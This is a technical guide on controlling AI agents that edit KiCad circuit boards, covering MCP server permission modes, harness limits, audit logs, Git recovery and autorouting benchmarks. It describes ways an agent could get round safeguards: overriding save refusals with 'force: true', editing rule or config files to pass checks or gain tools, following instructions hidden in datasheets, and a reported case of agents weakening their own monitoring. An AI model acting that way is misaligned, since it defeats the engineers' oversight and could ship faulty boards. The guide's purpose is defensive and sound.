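These classes are a useful start, but they describe what a tool does to software in general, and the risks on a circuit board are different. Deleting a trace has the highest rating, yet the design rule check will report the missing connection and the team can restore the file. Running that check has the second-highest rating, although an agent should do it as often as possible. Setting the design rules has only a medium rating, but if the agent lowers the minimum clearance from 0.2 to 0.1 mm, a board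 that the factory cannot make reliably may pass the check.

The tool that marks pins as deliberately unconnected has the same medium rating. An agent needs it for ordinary work because microcontrollers often have unused pins, but each mark also removes a warning. If the agent marked both CC pins on the thermometer's USB-C socket, the electrical rule check would no longer report them, but a USB-C charger would still not power the board. PolicyLayer classes the tool that downloads a part from an online registry as a read tool with a low rating, even though it brings in an outside file. A team can start from PolicyLayer's classes, but it should move any tool that can hide a fault or import a file into a stricter group.

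Avinash1286's version of the server asks for confirmation before destructive operations. It also refuses to save a board over a file that somebody else has changed since the agent loaded it, but the agent can override this refusal by adding `force: true` to the request. Similarly, KiCad Buddy will not build a manufacturing package while the design rule check reports errors, unless the caller tells it to. Such protections prevent accidents, but an agent that has decided to continue can switch them off. The harness should block the override or ask a person to approve it.

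The developer of the original server has moved new work to a successor called Konnect. According to the project's description on Claude Marketplaces, Konnect is a plugin for KiCad 10 with 171 tools, written in Rust. It uses the IPC API instead of the old bindings, so it should avoid the upgrade problem described above. It also includes design-review audits and a "manufacturing pipeline". A team should find out where that pipeline ends before giving an agent access to it. Individuals and open-source projects can use Konnect for free, and businesses can buy a commercial licence.

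Seeed Studio's *KiCad MCP Server* concentrates on analysis. Its listed features include tracing connections from pin to pin, inspecting the board's routing and running both rule checks through `kicad-cli`. This kind of server suits an agent that only reviews designs. The team should still read the full list of tools first, since some may also be able to change the design. The server's board analysis uses the old Python bindings, so it will need an update for KiCad 11.

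Of these servers, kicad-mcp-pro has the clearest system of limits. KiCad MCP Pro's *kicad-mcp-pro Changelog* (2026) lists four operating modes among the new features of version 3.6.0, from May 2026, and KiCad MCP Pro's *Configuration* describes them:

- `readonly`, the default, lets the agent inspect the project and run both rule checks.
- `write` adds changes to the schematic and board, and saving.
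- `manufacturing` adds the manufacturing package to the read-only tools but keeps the general editing tools hidden.
- `experimental` makes everything available, including routing and unstable tools.

The server applies the mode both when it lists tools for the agent and when it carries out calls, so it should still refuse an agent that guesses the name of a hidden tool. Separating `write` from `manufacturing` is especially useful because an agent in manufacturing mode cannot move a component while it prepares the files, so the package should match the design that a person last saw.

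Whether an agent can bypass the server's own check before release depends on how the team configures the server. KiCad MCP Pro's *Tools Reference* states that the tool for exporting a manufacturing package runs only if the project passes a full set of checks. But the broader configurations also include basic export tools that skip those checks. An agent with these tools could export much the same files one by one.

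### Permissions for the thermometer board

The table below lists the permissions for an agent that designs the thermometer board. The team first copies the project folder for the agent and keeps the original where the agent cannot access it.

| Action | Example | Permission | How the team enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and checking | Listing the nets, viewing the board, running ERC and DRC | Free | Read tools are always available |
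| Editing | Moving the sensor away from the regulator, adding a 5.1-kilohm resistor | Free inside the project copy | The server and the operating system allow changes only in that folder |
| Exporting | Producing Gerber files for inspection | Free inside the project copy | As for editing, with no means of uploading |
| Deleting | Removing a capacitor, clearing the board outline | A person approves | The harness stops and asks |
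| Changing rules | Reducing the clearance, editing net classes, marking pins as unconnected | A person approves | The harness stops and asks, and the final check uses a protected copy of the rules |
| Adding outside files | Downloading a footprint, updating a library | A person approves | The agent can read the library folder but not write to it |
| General commands | Opening a shell, running KiCad commands by name | Absent | The harness does not offer the tools |
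| Ordering and payment | Uploading the release package, paying the manufacturer | Absent | The agent has no tool, login or network access for it |

Giving the agent no way to place an order is a stronger control than requiring a person to approve each order, because a tired engineer can approve the wrong request. A later section covers who places the order and who holds the payment details.

With kicad-mcp-pro, the first part of the set-up could be:

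```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "kicad": {
      "command": "kicad-mcp-pro",
      "args": ["serve", "--mode", "write"],
      "env": {
        "KICAD_MCP_WORKSPACE_ROOT": "/work/thermometer-agent"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The last setting lets the server read and write project files only in one folder. Without it, the limit is the active project's folder, which an agent could change by using the server's tool to open another project.

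A mode set on the command line, as here, takes precedence over one in a configuration file. If the mode were only in a file that the agent can edit, the agent could give itself more tools at the next restart. For the same reason, the configuration above should be in a folder where the agent cannot write.

These settings do not cover every row of the table. According to the documentation, the `write` mode has no separate permission for deletions or rule changes, so the harness must ask for approval before it passes those calls to the server. The harness also has options that turn off its protection. kicad-sch-api's *MCP Server Usage Examples*, the guide to a smaller server for schematics, tells users to start Claude Code without the option that skips permission prompts. With that option, the actions that need approval in the table would run without it.

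### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enough

If a team wrote the whole table into the prompt, a good model would probably follow it most of the time. But it might also misinterpret the table, lose track of it in a long session or treat the present case as an exception. For example, an agent told to remove every design rule violation might judge a clearance of 0.15 mm acceptable and change the rule to allow it. If the agent has no tool for changing the rule, it has to move the trace or report that it cannot.

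The prompt should still state the limits. An agent that knows it may not change the rules can plan within them and explain what it needs, instead of trying one forbidden call after another.

Limits in the server cover only calls that pass through it. Coding harnesses normally include a shell and a text editor. KiCad's design rules are in text files in the project folder, so an agent with either tool can change them without calling the server. The operating system can limit these tools too. If the agent and its server run under a separate user account that can write only to the project copy, every program they start has the same restriction. A container, which gives a group of programs its own restricted view of the computer, can do the same.

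A restricted account does not fully protect files when the agent uses the IPC API to control the engineer's open copy of KiCad. That copy runs under the engineer's account and can open and save files wherever the engineer can, so a request from the agent could change files that the agent cannot change directly. The agent therefore needs its own copy of KiCad, running under the restricted account. KiCad also generates a token for each running copy, but its documentation describes the token as a way to tell copies apart and detect restarts, so a team should not treat it as a password.

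The project copy still contains the rule files, and the agent needs to read them. Making them read-only can interfere with KiCad, which updates the project file during normal work. A simpler safeguard is to store the approved rules somewhere else and restore them before the final design rule check, so that any changes the agent made to the rules in its copy don't affect the result of that check.

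The team should test the limits before the first real job. On a scratch project, it can ask the agent to delete a component, save a file outside the folder, change the minimum clearance and open a manufacturer's website, and confirm that each attempt stops at the point listed in the table. Somebody should also make the same tool calls by hand, because the model may decline a request by itself, which would leave the limits untested.

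### What tight permissions cost

Every restriction makes the agent less useful. In read-only mode, an agent can discover that the thermometer's USB-C socket lacks its resistors, but an engineer has to add them, and so still does much of the work the agent was meant to save. Blocking the rule checks is worse, because the agent then can't find its own mistakes.

Approvals take time too. OpenAI's demonstration layout took just under three minutes. If a similar run stopped for 40 approvals and each took a person 30 seconds, the approvals would add 20 minutes. By the end, the person would probably be approving requests without reading them (see the section on human review).

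It helps to group related changes into fewer, larger approval requests. Routing involves constantly removing traces, so the agent could ask once for permission to redo all traces on the 3.3-volt net. It could also submit one list of all the microcontroller pins it wants to mark as unconnected, which an engineer can check against the schematic in a minute or two.

Limiting permissions can also push an agent towards a worse solution. If it cannot delete an unwanted capacitor, it might move the part outside the board outline. The capacitor would then remain in the parts list, and the team could pay for a component that the factory has nowhere to mount. An agent should always be able to stop and report that a limit is blocking its work, and the team should loosen any limit that repeatedly causes such reports without preventing harm.

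Network access requires the hardest compromise. An agent without it cannot upload a confidential design or place an order, but it also cannot look up datasheets or stock. It may then rely on part information from the model's training, which can be out of date or wrong. For the thermometer board, an engineer could put the datasheets for the sensor, regulator and microcontroller in a folder before the work starts. Larger projects may need access to a short list of distributors' and manufacturers' websites. The list should leave out any site that accepts orders, unless the agent can use it only while logged out.

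### Files and software from outside

Datasheets, downloaded footprints and forum posts come from third parties. Their text reaches the model together with the owner's instructions, and models cannot reliably distinguish the instructions they should follow from the rest of the text. An agent might therefore follow instructions that somebody has hidden in this material. The material can also mislead an agent by accident, for example if a datasheet describes a different version of the part.

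The permissions above are the most important defence because they limit what the agent can do even if it follows a bad instruction. An agent that can change only one project copy, has no passwords and cannot send files anywhere can do little harm beyond spoiling that copy. It also helps to limit an agent's permissions while it reads documents. For example, one agent with no editing tools can read the sensor's datasheet and fill in a fixed form with the supply voltage, pin numbers and package dimensions. A second agent then designs the board from the form without seeing the datasheet. This loses some information, such as placement advice that does not fit the form, and a person still has to check the numbers against the datasheet.

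Datasheets should come from the manufacturer's own website, and symbols and footprints from a library that the team has checked. The agent can read this library but not change it. When it needs a new part, it puts the files in a separate folder, and an engineer inspects them before they enter the library. When Avinash1286's server downloads from a parts registry, it accepts only files that come from approved websites, have an expected type and are below a certain size. These checks reduce the number of places a bad file can come from, but they do not examine what a footprint or its description contains. KiCad documents can also embed other files, including datasheets and 3D models, so a borrowed project may contain more unchecked text than its schematic shows.

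The automation server is third-party software that runs on the engineer's computer with the permissions of whichever account starts it. A malicious or careless version could ignore every mode and folder limit it advertises. KiCad Buddy's page on PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, states that PyPI distributes packages and does not audit them. The page also has a signed record of which source repository produced the release. This record helps a team confirm that nobody replaced the package along the way, but it does not show that the code is safe. KiCad Buddy's instructions also tell users to install directly from GitHub, which gives them the current code there, and the signed record does not cover that code.

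A team should therefore choose one version of the server, have somebody read the code that writes files and uses the network, and install that version on every computer. The packages the server depends on also need fixed versions. KiCad can install a Python plugin's declared dependencies automatically, so a single plugin may bring in several packages that nobody on the team chose. The team should install updates on a test computer first, compare the new list of tools with the old one, and repeat the attempts to break the limits.

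Some servers can also accept connections over a network. According to its changelog, the container version of kicad-mcp-pro listens on all of the container's network interfaces. Unless the team restricts connections to the agent's own computer, other machines may be able to reach the server and use the same tools as the agent.

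## Recording every change and being able to undo it

An agent can make hundreds of changes in an hour, and a fault in one of them may stay hidden until the boards arrive a week later. The team then has to find that change and reverse it without losing the rest of the work. The team can do most of this with version control, but it also needs an audit log to link each change to its cause.

### Version control for a board

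Git, the most widely used version control program, stores successive versions of a folder. Each version is called a commit. A branch is a separate line of commits that the team can later merge into the main design or discard. KiCad's design files are text, so Git can store them the same way it stores source code.

Each task should have its own branch, starting from a version that a person has approved. If the agent tries to move the thermometer's sensor and damages the routing, the team deletes the branch and still has the approved board.

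The branch should have one commit for each design decision that a reviewer could accept or reject separately, such as moving a sensor and redrawing its traces. Committing after every tool call would store many half-routed boards, and a single commit for a whole session would mix good decisions with bad ones.

Small commits also make faults easier to find. Suppose the finished board has a 5-volt trace that is too thin, and the branch has 64 commits. The team checks the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the fault, and so on. They find the commit responsible in six checks, and the command `git bisect` picks the versions to check automatically.

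The repository, where Git keeps its history, has to contain more than the schematic and the board:

| Files | What the team loses without them |
|---|---|
| Schematic sheets (`.kicad_sch`) and board (`.kicad_pcb`) | The design itself |
| Project settings (`.kicad_pro`) | Minimum clearances, net classes and the list of violations that somebody chose to ignore |
| Custom rules (`.kicad_dru`) | Extra rules, such as a wider gap around one net |
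| Project libraries and library tables | The source of each symbol and footprint |
| Requirements, datasheets and check reports | The reasons for the design and the evidence that it passed |

Git can ignore the `.kicad_prl` file, which holds one user's display settings, along with lock files and automatic backups. The schematic and the board belong in the same commit, because an old board restored beside a new schematic no longer matches the schematic's netlist.

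In the set-up described earlier, the agent has no shell, so the harness runs Git after each step. The repository should be outside the project copy. An agent that can write to the repository can rewrite the history. It can also add a hook, a script that Git starts automatically, and the hook would run with the harness's permissions instead of the agent's. Git accepts separate locations for the history and the working files:

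```bash
cd /work/thermometer-agent
export GIT_DIR=/records/thermometer.git
export GIT_WORK_TREE=/work/thermometer-agent

git switch -c move-sensor
# The agent moves the sensor, redraws its traces and saves the board.
git add --all
git commit -m "Move sensor U3 away from regulator U2"
```

Only one branch at a time should change the layout. Git merges the file as lines of text and doesn't check the copper they describe, so a merged board could open normally but have traces from different nets crossing each other.

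### Comparing two versions

Git can list the lines that differ between two commits. For a rule file this list is usually readable, but for a layout it rarely is. This is the part that moves the sensor:

```diff
 (footprint "thermometer:Temp_Sensor"
   (layer "F.Cu")
-  (at 14.2 9.5)
+  (at 34.8 9.5)
```

A reviewer would have to know that the regulator is at (9, 9.5) to work out that the distance between the two parts has grown from 5.2 to 25.8 mm. The commit also replaces the traces that led to the sensor, each with its own coordinates. The ground copper has to go around the new traces, so KiCad stores a new outline for it, which alone can add hundreds of numbers.

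A rendered comparison solves this problem by drawing both versions and highlighting the differences. KiBot, which automates KiCad's outputs, has two outputs for this, Diff and KiRi. According to KiBot's *Changelog* (2026), version 1.9.1 from July lets a team give KiRi an exact list of commits to compare and exclude uncommitted changes. Both options help because the reviewer should see the stored versions, not whatever the agent has done since.

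Pictures show where things are, but a reviewer can easily miss a missing connection among many lines. A netlist comparison exports the netlist from both versions and lists the pins that have joined or left each net. If the agent adds the two missing resistors to the thermometer's USB-C socket, the whole result is three lines:

```text
CC1   J1.A5    ->  J1.A5, R3.1
CC2   J1.B5    ->  J1.B5, R4.1
GND   added:       R3.2, R4.2
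```

The comparison should match nets by their pins, because KiCad generates names for unnamed nets and may change those names when a component is renamed. A comparison that finds no differences confirms that redrawing a schematic has not changed the circuit.

A parts-list comparison finds changes that leave every connection the same, such as a different resistor value or manufacturer's part number. It works best when each component has its own row. Many parts lists group identical components into one row, so changing a single resistor alters two rows and their quantities.

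No single comparison finds every change:

| Change to the thermometer board | Layout picture | Netlist | Parts list | Text of the settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor moves next to the regulator | Yes | No | No | No |
| A CC pin loses its resistor connection | Sometimes | Yes | No | No |
| A CC resistor changes from 5.1 to 51 kilohms | No | No | Yes | No |
| The minimum clearance falls from 0.2 to 0.1 mm | No | No | No | Yes |

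The harness can produce all four after each commit. A person then needs to read only the ones with differences.

### KiCad's own transactions

Git sees only saved files. For changes in an open editor, KiCad's undo list is quicker, and a program that uses the IPC API can group several edits into one entry on that list. KiCad calls such a group a commit, but it is unrelated to a Git commit, and "transaction" is a less confusing name. A transaction has the following steps:

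1. The program asks KiCad to begin a transaction and receives an identifier.
2. It creates, updates or deletes items on the board. KiCad's *editor_commands.proto*, the file that defines these requests in version 9, specifies that the changes stay pending and do not yet appear in the editor.
3. It ends the transaction with the identifier and a short description. KiCad applies the changes together, and a person can reverse all of them with one undo.
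4. If something has gone wrong, the program drops the transaction instead, and KiCad reverts the pending changes.

In Python, moving the sensor looks like this:

```python
from kipy import KiCad
from kipy.geometry import Vector2
from kipy.util.units import from_mm

board = KiCad(client_name="thermometer-agent").get_board()
sensor = next(f for f in board.get_footprints()
              if f.reference_field.text.value == "U3")

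commit = board.begin_commit()
try:
    sensor.position = Vector2.from_xy(from_mm(34.8), from_mm(9.5))
    board.update_items([sensor])
    board.push_commit(commit, "Move sensor U3 away from regulator U2")
except Exception:
    board.drop_commit(commit)
    raise
```

The example handles outright errors, but a request can also fail without returning an overall error. According to the same definitions, KiCad may return an overall status of OK even if it created none of the requested items, and it reports failures item by item. If an agent asks for ten vias and KiCad rejects three, a server that reads only the overall status will commit only the other seven. The server should check the status of every item and drop the transaction if any failed.

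The fixed client name in the example helps a restarted program drop a transaction left open by a crash. KiCad's *api_handler_editor.cpp*, part of the development code, allows each client one open transaction and stores it under the client's name. It accepts a drop request without the right identifier, in case the client has lost that identifier. But KiCad's Python library picks a random name unless the program supplies one, so a program that doesn't would have a new name after restarting and could not reach its old transaction. A drop request can also fail while KiCad is busy.

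If a program never begins a transaction, each request becomes a separate undo step. KiCad's *api_handler_board.cpp* gives these steps general labels such as "Modified items via API", so an engineer reading a long undo list can't tell from the labels which step moved a particular component.

Some servers handle transactions inconsistently. Glama's copy of *ipc_backend.py*, from the December 2025 version of KiCAD-MCP-Server, has functions to begin, commit and roll back a group of edits. But its function for moving a component begins its own transaction, and KiCad refuses a second one from the same client, so a move inside a larger group should fail. A team can test its own server by asking for three moves as one group and then pressing undo once.

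### Changes that transactions miss

The editor keeps its undo list only while it is open. It also undoes changes only in reverse order, so an engineer who wants to reverse the agent's third change has to undo every later change first.

Transactions do not cover several kinds of change. In KiCad 10, an agent edits schematics, rule files and libraries as text, and only Git can restore the earlier versions. Even in the open editor, the development code changes the page settings and title block outside the transaction. The title block holds the revision letter, so an agent could relabel revision B as revision A, and dropping its transaction would not restore the letter.

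KiCad's older Python bindings have no undo. Glama's *KiCAD IPC Backend Implementation Status* (2025) describes a server that switches to them automatically when it has no IPC connection. If somebody closes KiCad in the middle of a job, the agent could therefore lose the ability to undo. The server also used the older bindings to delete traces even when the connection worked.

Placing a component was even riskier. The December code loads the saved board from disk, adds the component, writes the file and makes the editor reload it. If an engineer had just moved the USB-C socket without saving, the reload would discard that move. The server has changed a lot since then, but an engineer can test any version by moving one part by hand, leaving the board unsaved, having the agent place another part, and checking whether the first part stays where it was.

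A format upgrade rewrites a file in place. Adom's *KiCad bridge verbs*, the reference for another tool that connects agents to KiCad, warns that the upgrade command has no trial mode and that open KiCad windows keep the old version in memory afterwards. The team should close KiCad, make a Git commit, run the upgrade and commit the result separately. Otherwise a one-resistor change could be hard to find among thousands of reformatted lines.

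The safest routine is to end the transaction, save the board, run the checks and then make the Git commit.

### The audit log

Git shows what changed, but not which model made the change, which tool it used or who approved it. An audit log records this for every tool call:

| Field | Content | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Date and time in UTC | Puts events from several computers in order |
| Model version | The provider's full identifier, plus the harness and its version | Shows whether a fault began with an upgrade |
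| Tool | Name of the tool and version of the server | Separates a model's mistake from a server bug |
| Arguments | Exactly what the agent sent | Lets somebody repeat the call |
| File hashes | A hash of each changed file before and after | Ties the entry to exact versions of the design |
| Check results | ERC and DRC counts after the change | Shows when a violation first appeared |
| Approver | The person's name and the time, or "none required" | Shows who accepted the change |

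A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Any change to the file produces a different hash, so the release package needs hashes to make changes to its files detectable.

On the thermometer board, suppose the agent has removed a surplus capacitor from the schematic and now wants to delete its footprint from the layout. Deletions need approval, so the entry names a person. The example shortens the hashes and version numbers:

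```json
{
  "entry": 212,
  "time": "2026-12-03T14:07:31Z",
  "model": "Claude Fable 5.2",
  "harness": "Claude Code",
  "tool": "delete_component",
  "arguments": {"reference": "C7"},
  "files": {
    "thermometer.kicad_pcb": {
      "before": "sha256:5e1c...a904",
      "after": "sha256:b37f...210d"
    }
  },
  "checks": {"erc_errors": 0, "drc_errors": 0, "unconnected": 2},
  "approver": {"name": "R. Novak", "time": "2026-12-03T14:07:22Z"},
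  "previous_entry": "sha256:91d0...7c3e"
}
```

The two unconnected items are traces the agent has not drawn yet. The last field holds a hash of entry 211, so anyone who alters or removes that entry breaks the chain.

The hashes can also reveal changes that bypassed the log. If the next entry for this board begins with a hash other than `b37f...210d`, the file changed between the two entries. An engineer may just have saved the board by hand, but someone should check.

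The log must be stored somewhere the agent cannot write to. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. The best place to record calls is a small program between the harness and the automation server. This program should run under its own account and send its entries to another computer. It should record each call before passing it on, so that the call is still on record if something crashes, and add the result afterwards.

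KiCad's own log cannot replace this one. If a configuration file contains the line `EnableAPILogging=1`, KiCad writes every IPC request and response to `api.log`. The file grows quickly, and KiCad's developers intend it for debugging. It does not record text edits, and it is in the user's KiCad folder, which an agent can usually change if KiCad runs under the agent's account. The log is still useful for checking which requests a server actually sent to KiCad.

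### Circuits written as code

Some teams avoid the problem of unreadable schematic files by writing the circuit as code. In atopile's language, correcting a USB-C resistor is a change to one line:

```diff
-cc1_pulldown.resistance = 51kohm +/- 1%
+cc1_pulldown.resistance = 5.1kohm +/- 1%
```

Zener, from Diode Computers, is a similar language based on Starlark, a restricted dialect of Python. In both languages, a reviewer can read a change without special software, comment on the exact line, and see the reason for it in a note beside it. An agent can also edit this code with the skills it uses for other programs.

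Code makes a change easier to review, but a whole circuit is often easier to review as a drawing. An engineer looking at a well-drawn schematic can see at once that a regulator has no output capacitor. To find the same mistake in code, the engineer has to read several modules and work out how they connect. A short code change can also have a large effect, such as when ten boards share a regulator module and one new version number alters all ten. When the tool automatically chooses parts to fit the stated values, the parts list can change even though the code has not. Reviewers of code therefore still need the netlist and parts-list comparisons.

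Neither language makes the layout easier to review, since the copper is still in a KiCad board file. Code offers little advantage for a design as small as the thermometer, whose schematic fits on one page. Code is more useful when a team reuses the same circuits on many boards, or when most of its reviewers are programmers.

### Proposing a change before making it

The records described so far document a change after the agent has made it. Copperhead, whose agent works on KiCad files in a Git repository, also requires the agent to write a proposal before making a change. The tools for editing design files stay locked until the program has validated that proposal. According to the vendor, the program rejects a change that breaks a documented limit, such as the power budget, and cites the relevant line.

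The program also does not start if the repository contains uncommitted changes, so a person's unfinished work does not end up in the same commit as the agent's. The program's edits leave the rest of each file identical byte for byte, which keeps the text comparison short. After an edit, it runs the electrical rule check and compares the project's documents with the schematic. It then adds entries to a decision log and a changelog, and commits.

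When the agent designs a whole board, it works in eight stages and commits each one after it passes a check. The layout stage requires a board without design rule violations, but the output stage requires only that the Gerber files exist. The whole layout goes into one commit, which is too coarse for tracing a fault to a single decision.

A validated proposal can still be wrong. In the vendor's sample session, the agent records a budget of 1.5 amps at 5 volts for the new USB-C socket. The comparison passes because the documents match the schematic, but the available current depends on the user's charger, and some chargers supply only 500 milliamps.

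The agent writes the decision log to explain why a part is there, which an audit log of tool calls cannot show. But because the decision log is the agent's own account of its work, the team should not use it as proof of what happened. A team with another harness can copy the practice by starting the agent in read-only mode and enabling the editing tools after a program or a person accepts its proposal.

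### A restore drill

A team should practise restoring a board before it has to. The drill works best when the person doing it did not set up the system, uses a computer that has never held the project, and gets no help from the agent. That person receives a copy of the thermometer board with the sensor deleted and the clearance rule lowered, and is asked to restore the last approved version.

The person finds the approval in the audit log, fetches the matching commit into an empty folder and opens it in the KiCad version that the team used at the time. A newer version might convert the files or apply different checks. The drill passes if all of these are true:

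- Every design file has the hash recorded in the log.
- The project opens without missing symbols, footprints or rule files.
- ERC and DRC give the same results as the stored reports.
- The netlist and parts list show no differences from the stored copies.
- The exported Gerber files describe the same copper and holes as before.
- The person finishes within a time set in advance, such as 30 minutes.

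Some differences are harmless. Gerber files usually contain their creation date, so a new export will have a different hash even if the board is identical. The team should compare the drawings instead, or remove the date lines before hashing. Git on Windows can change line endings when it restores text files, which alters their hashes, but a setting in `.gitattributes` prevents this. For layouts that differ only as text, kigadgets' *Package Design Rationale* describes a function, geohash, that turns a whole board into a single integer. Two boards with different integers need closer inspection.

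A missing library is harder to notice because KiCad stores a copy of each footprint in the board file, so the restored board looks complete even if the library is gone. Somebody would notice the loss only when trying to update a footprint. During the drill, the person should therefore update one footprint from its library and confirm that nothing changes.

The second half of the drill reverses one decision and keeps the later ones. The person uses `git revert` on the commit that moved the sensor, then runs the design rule check. This often fails on a layout because traces added later may run through the sensor's old position. The team must then return to the commit before the move and have the agent repeat the later steps, so the drill should also measure how long that takes.

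## Using autorouters and routing agents

A routed board can contain hundreds of trace segments. An agent can pass all the routing to an autorouter, draw the traces one at a time with KiCad's routing functions, or plan the paths and let KiCad draw them. These methods differ widely in how many boards they finish. In all three, an electrical requirement affects the copper only after somebody writes it as a rule.

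### How a router finds a path

Autorouters have used maze search since C. Y. Lee described it in 1961. The router divides the board into small squares and searches outward from one pad until it reaches another. The board below has one copper layer and 25 squares. Net A has to join the pads at the left and right edges. Net B already occupies three squares down the middle, so A cannot use them.

```text
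2  3  4  5  6
1  2  B  6  7
A  1  B  7  A
1  2  B  6  7
2  3  4  5  6
```

The router writes 1 in every free square that touches the left-hand pad, 2 in every free square that touches a 1, and so on. The right-hand pad touches squares numbered 7, so it is eight steps away. The router then walks back from that pad through a 7, a 6, a 5 and so on down to 1, and these squares become the trace. If the numbers stop spreading before they reach the pad, no path exists.

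Real boards need a much finer grid. According to Song and colleagues, the free autorouter KiCadRoutingTools uses a 0.1 mm grid by default, which would divide a 40 by 25 mm thermometer board into 200,000 squares over its two layers. A via counts as a step from one layer to the other, and routers usually give it a higher penalty than an ordinary step.

Maze search finds a shortest path for one net but doesn't account for the nets that come later. If the router had started with A on the empty board, the shortest path would have run straight across the middle row, from edge to edge, and cut B's upper pad off from its lower one. Starting with B leaves room for both nets, although A then needs eight steps instead of four. Song and colleagues saw the effect of routing order on a real adapter board, where an agent succeeded when it began with one net and failed when it began with another.

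Drawing the shortest nets first would have worked in this example, but no simple ordering works on every board. Trying every order is impractical, since even 20 nets can be ordered in about 2.4 quintillion ways. Routers therefore make an initial attempt and correct it. In rip-up and retry, a router that finds B blocked removes A, draws B, and then searches for a new path for A. Two nets could displace each other forever, so some routers limit the number of removals. Others raise the penalty for using a disputed square after every round, until the router moves one of the nets to a detour with a lower total penalty.

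Push-and-shove routing moves existing traces instead of removing them. A new trace 0.2 mm wide with 0.2 mm of clearance on each side needs a gap of 0.6 mm. If two existing traces are 0.5 mm apart, the router can shift one by 0.1 mm and draw the new trace between them. KiCad's router can also go around an obstacle or stop when it reaches one. Shoving cannot move a pad, and it cannot help where there is no spare space.

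### What the router's input leaves out

An autorouter works from the pads, board outline, netlist, permitted layers, trace widths, via sizes and clearances. Leaving out even one of these can ruin the result. OrthoRoute, a router that runs on graphics processors, spaces its traces on a fixed 0.4 mm grid by default, whatever clearances the board specifies. In Song and colleagues' tests on small boards, it left an average of almost 100 rule violations per board. Its developer, bbenchoff, describes it in *OrthoRoute* as a tool for designs with thousands of nets, so these boards were far from its intended use. The developer also gives the general advice to "never trust the autorouter".

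The netlist specifies which pads belong together, but not what the connection carries. A team has to translate the missing information into geometry:

| Requirement | What can go wrong without a rule | Rule that a team can write |
|---|---|---|
| Current | A supply trace is as thin as a data line, so it overheats or loses voltage | Minimum width for those nets |
| Matched pair | The two traces of a fast data link take separate paths | Limits on their spacing, on the length they run apart, and on their difference in length |
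| Return path | A trace on the back cuts through the ground copper beneath a fast signal | An area on the back layer where traces may not run |
| Heat | Ground copper carries the regulator's heat to the temperature sensor | An area around the sensor that the ground copper must avoid |
| High voltage | Copper at mains voltage comes too close to copper that a person can touch | Minimum distances between the two groups of nets |

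Every signal current has to flow back to its source, but the netlist doesn't list this return path as a separate connection. When the signal is fast, most of the return current flows in the ground copper directly beneath the trace. If another trace cuts a slot in that copper, the current has to go around the slot, and the larger loop emits and picks up more interference. The ground net is still connected, so nothing in the netlist makes a router avoid the slot.

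KiCad's *Editing a board* describes rule areas, which can keep items and copper fill out of part of a board or give that part its own design rules. Song and colleagues list KiCad checks for pair spacing, differences in length, and creepage, the shortest distance between two conductors along the board's surface. These checks can't report anything until the team sets a limit for them.

A limit with the wrong value is no better than a missing one. Altium's *Routing Rule Types*, part of the manual for a commercial design program, explains that one width rule governs hand routing, autorouting and the design rule check, so both routing methods will apply a wrong width and the check will not catch it.

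According to Quilter's *Differential Pairs*, the company's router recognises a matched pair automatically if both nets are in a suitable net class and their names end in a known pair of suffixes, such as plus and minus. If an agent named the two USB data nets `USB_DATA` and `USB_RETURN`, the router would not recognise the pair automatically, even though the circuit is correct.

### Three ways to divide the work

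**The agent calls an autorouter.** Freerouting is a free autorouter for any design program that supports Specctra DSN, a text format for unrouted boards. The automation server exports the board as a DSN file, starts Freerouting, and imports the resulting session file, which contains the traces and vias. Supported Systems, which rewrote Freerouting in Python as *freeroute*, describes these two files as the entire connection between the router and the design tool. The agent therefore places the components and sets the widths and clearances before routing. Afterward, it reads the list of missing connections and moves a part or changes a rule before the next attempt.

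Freerouting is quick, taking an average of about 7 seconds on small boards and 10 on medium ones in Song and colleagues' tests. But the agent can't influence the routing while it runs and sees only the finished result.

**The agent routes step by step.** In PCBWorld, Song and colleagues' test environment, an agent can extend a trace, add a via or let KiCad complete the connection to the nearest pad at each step. KiCad works out the exact geometry, which proved essential. Song and colleagues had GPT-5.4 route the same small boards in three ways and counted how many came out clean in the best of five attempts. The model finished 65% of boards when it saw the result of every action, 19% when it had to write the whole list of actions in advance, and 2% when it wrote the traces directly into the board file. Agents should therefore not draw copper by editing KiCad's files as text.

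Routing step by step is slow because every action requires a call to the model. GPT-5.4 needed nearly four minutes and about 425,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process) for an average small board. The agents in this test also had no action for deleting a finished trace, so an early mistake often stayed in the way. They also could not see areas of copper fill, such as the ground plane that most two-layer boards have.

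**The agent plans and the engine draws.** PCBRouteAgent uses the model only where ordinary routing gets stuck. It works in these steps:

1. A program finds the shortest set of links that joins all pads of each net, and puts the nets with the least total length first.
2. It draws a corridor for each link, a rectangle around the two pads with a margin of 1.5 mm. If the link has to change layers, the program also marks a region for the via.
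3. KiCad's push-and-shove router draws the trace inside the corridor. If it fails, the program tries other points, a detour or a different starting pad.
4. If the link still fails, the program restores the board to its state before the attempt. It then reports to the model where the trace stopped, what blocked it and where a via would fit.
5. The model changes the corridor, the via region or the order of the nets, and KiCad tries again. The model may revise the plan up to 12 times per board and four times per link.

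*PCBRouteAgent* compares this arrangement with step-by-step routing, using Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model, for both. Over 247 boards, the planning agent made 172 model calls and the step-by-step agent made 22,529. Planning cut the total running time from 36.4 to 2.6 hours and the cost from $20.72 to $4.77. On one large board, the planning agent made 84 of 86 connections with five calls, while the step-by-step agent made 10 before reaching its limit of 403 actions.

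### How many boards come out clean

Song and colleagues published PCBWorld in July 2026 with 679 real boards from open-source projects. Each board keeps its components in place but loses its traces. A method succeeds on a board only if it connects every net and KiCad reports no rule violation at error level. Large boards are expensive to test, so the published scores for real boards come from 109 of the 679. PCBRouteAgent followed in November 2026 and added ten of the large boards. The results below count single attempts:

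| Method | Small, up to 31 pads (99 boards) | Medium, up to 100 pads (10 boards) | Large, over 100 pads (10 boards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human layout | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Freerouting | 75% | 64% | 30% |
| PCBWorld's best trained policy on small boards, without a language model | 81% | 22% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | 42% | 0% | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, step by step | 34.3% | 0% | 0% |
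| PCBRouteAgent without a language model | 53.5% | 0% | 0% |
| PCBRouteAgent with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 92.9% | 80% | 10% |
| PCBRouteAgent with Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.9% | 100% | 40% |

With a 32-pin microcontroller and a 16-pin USB-C socket, the thermometer board would be in the medium group.

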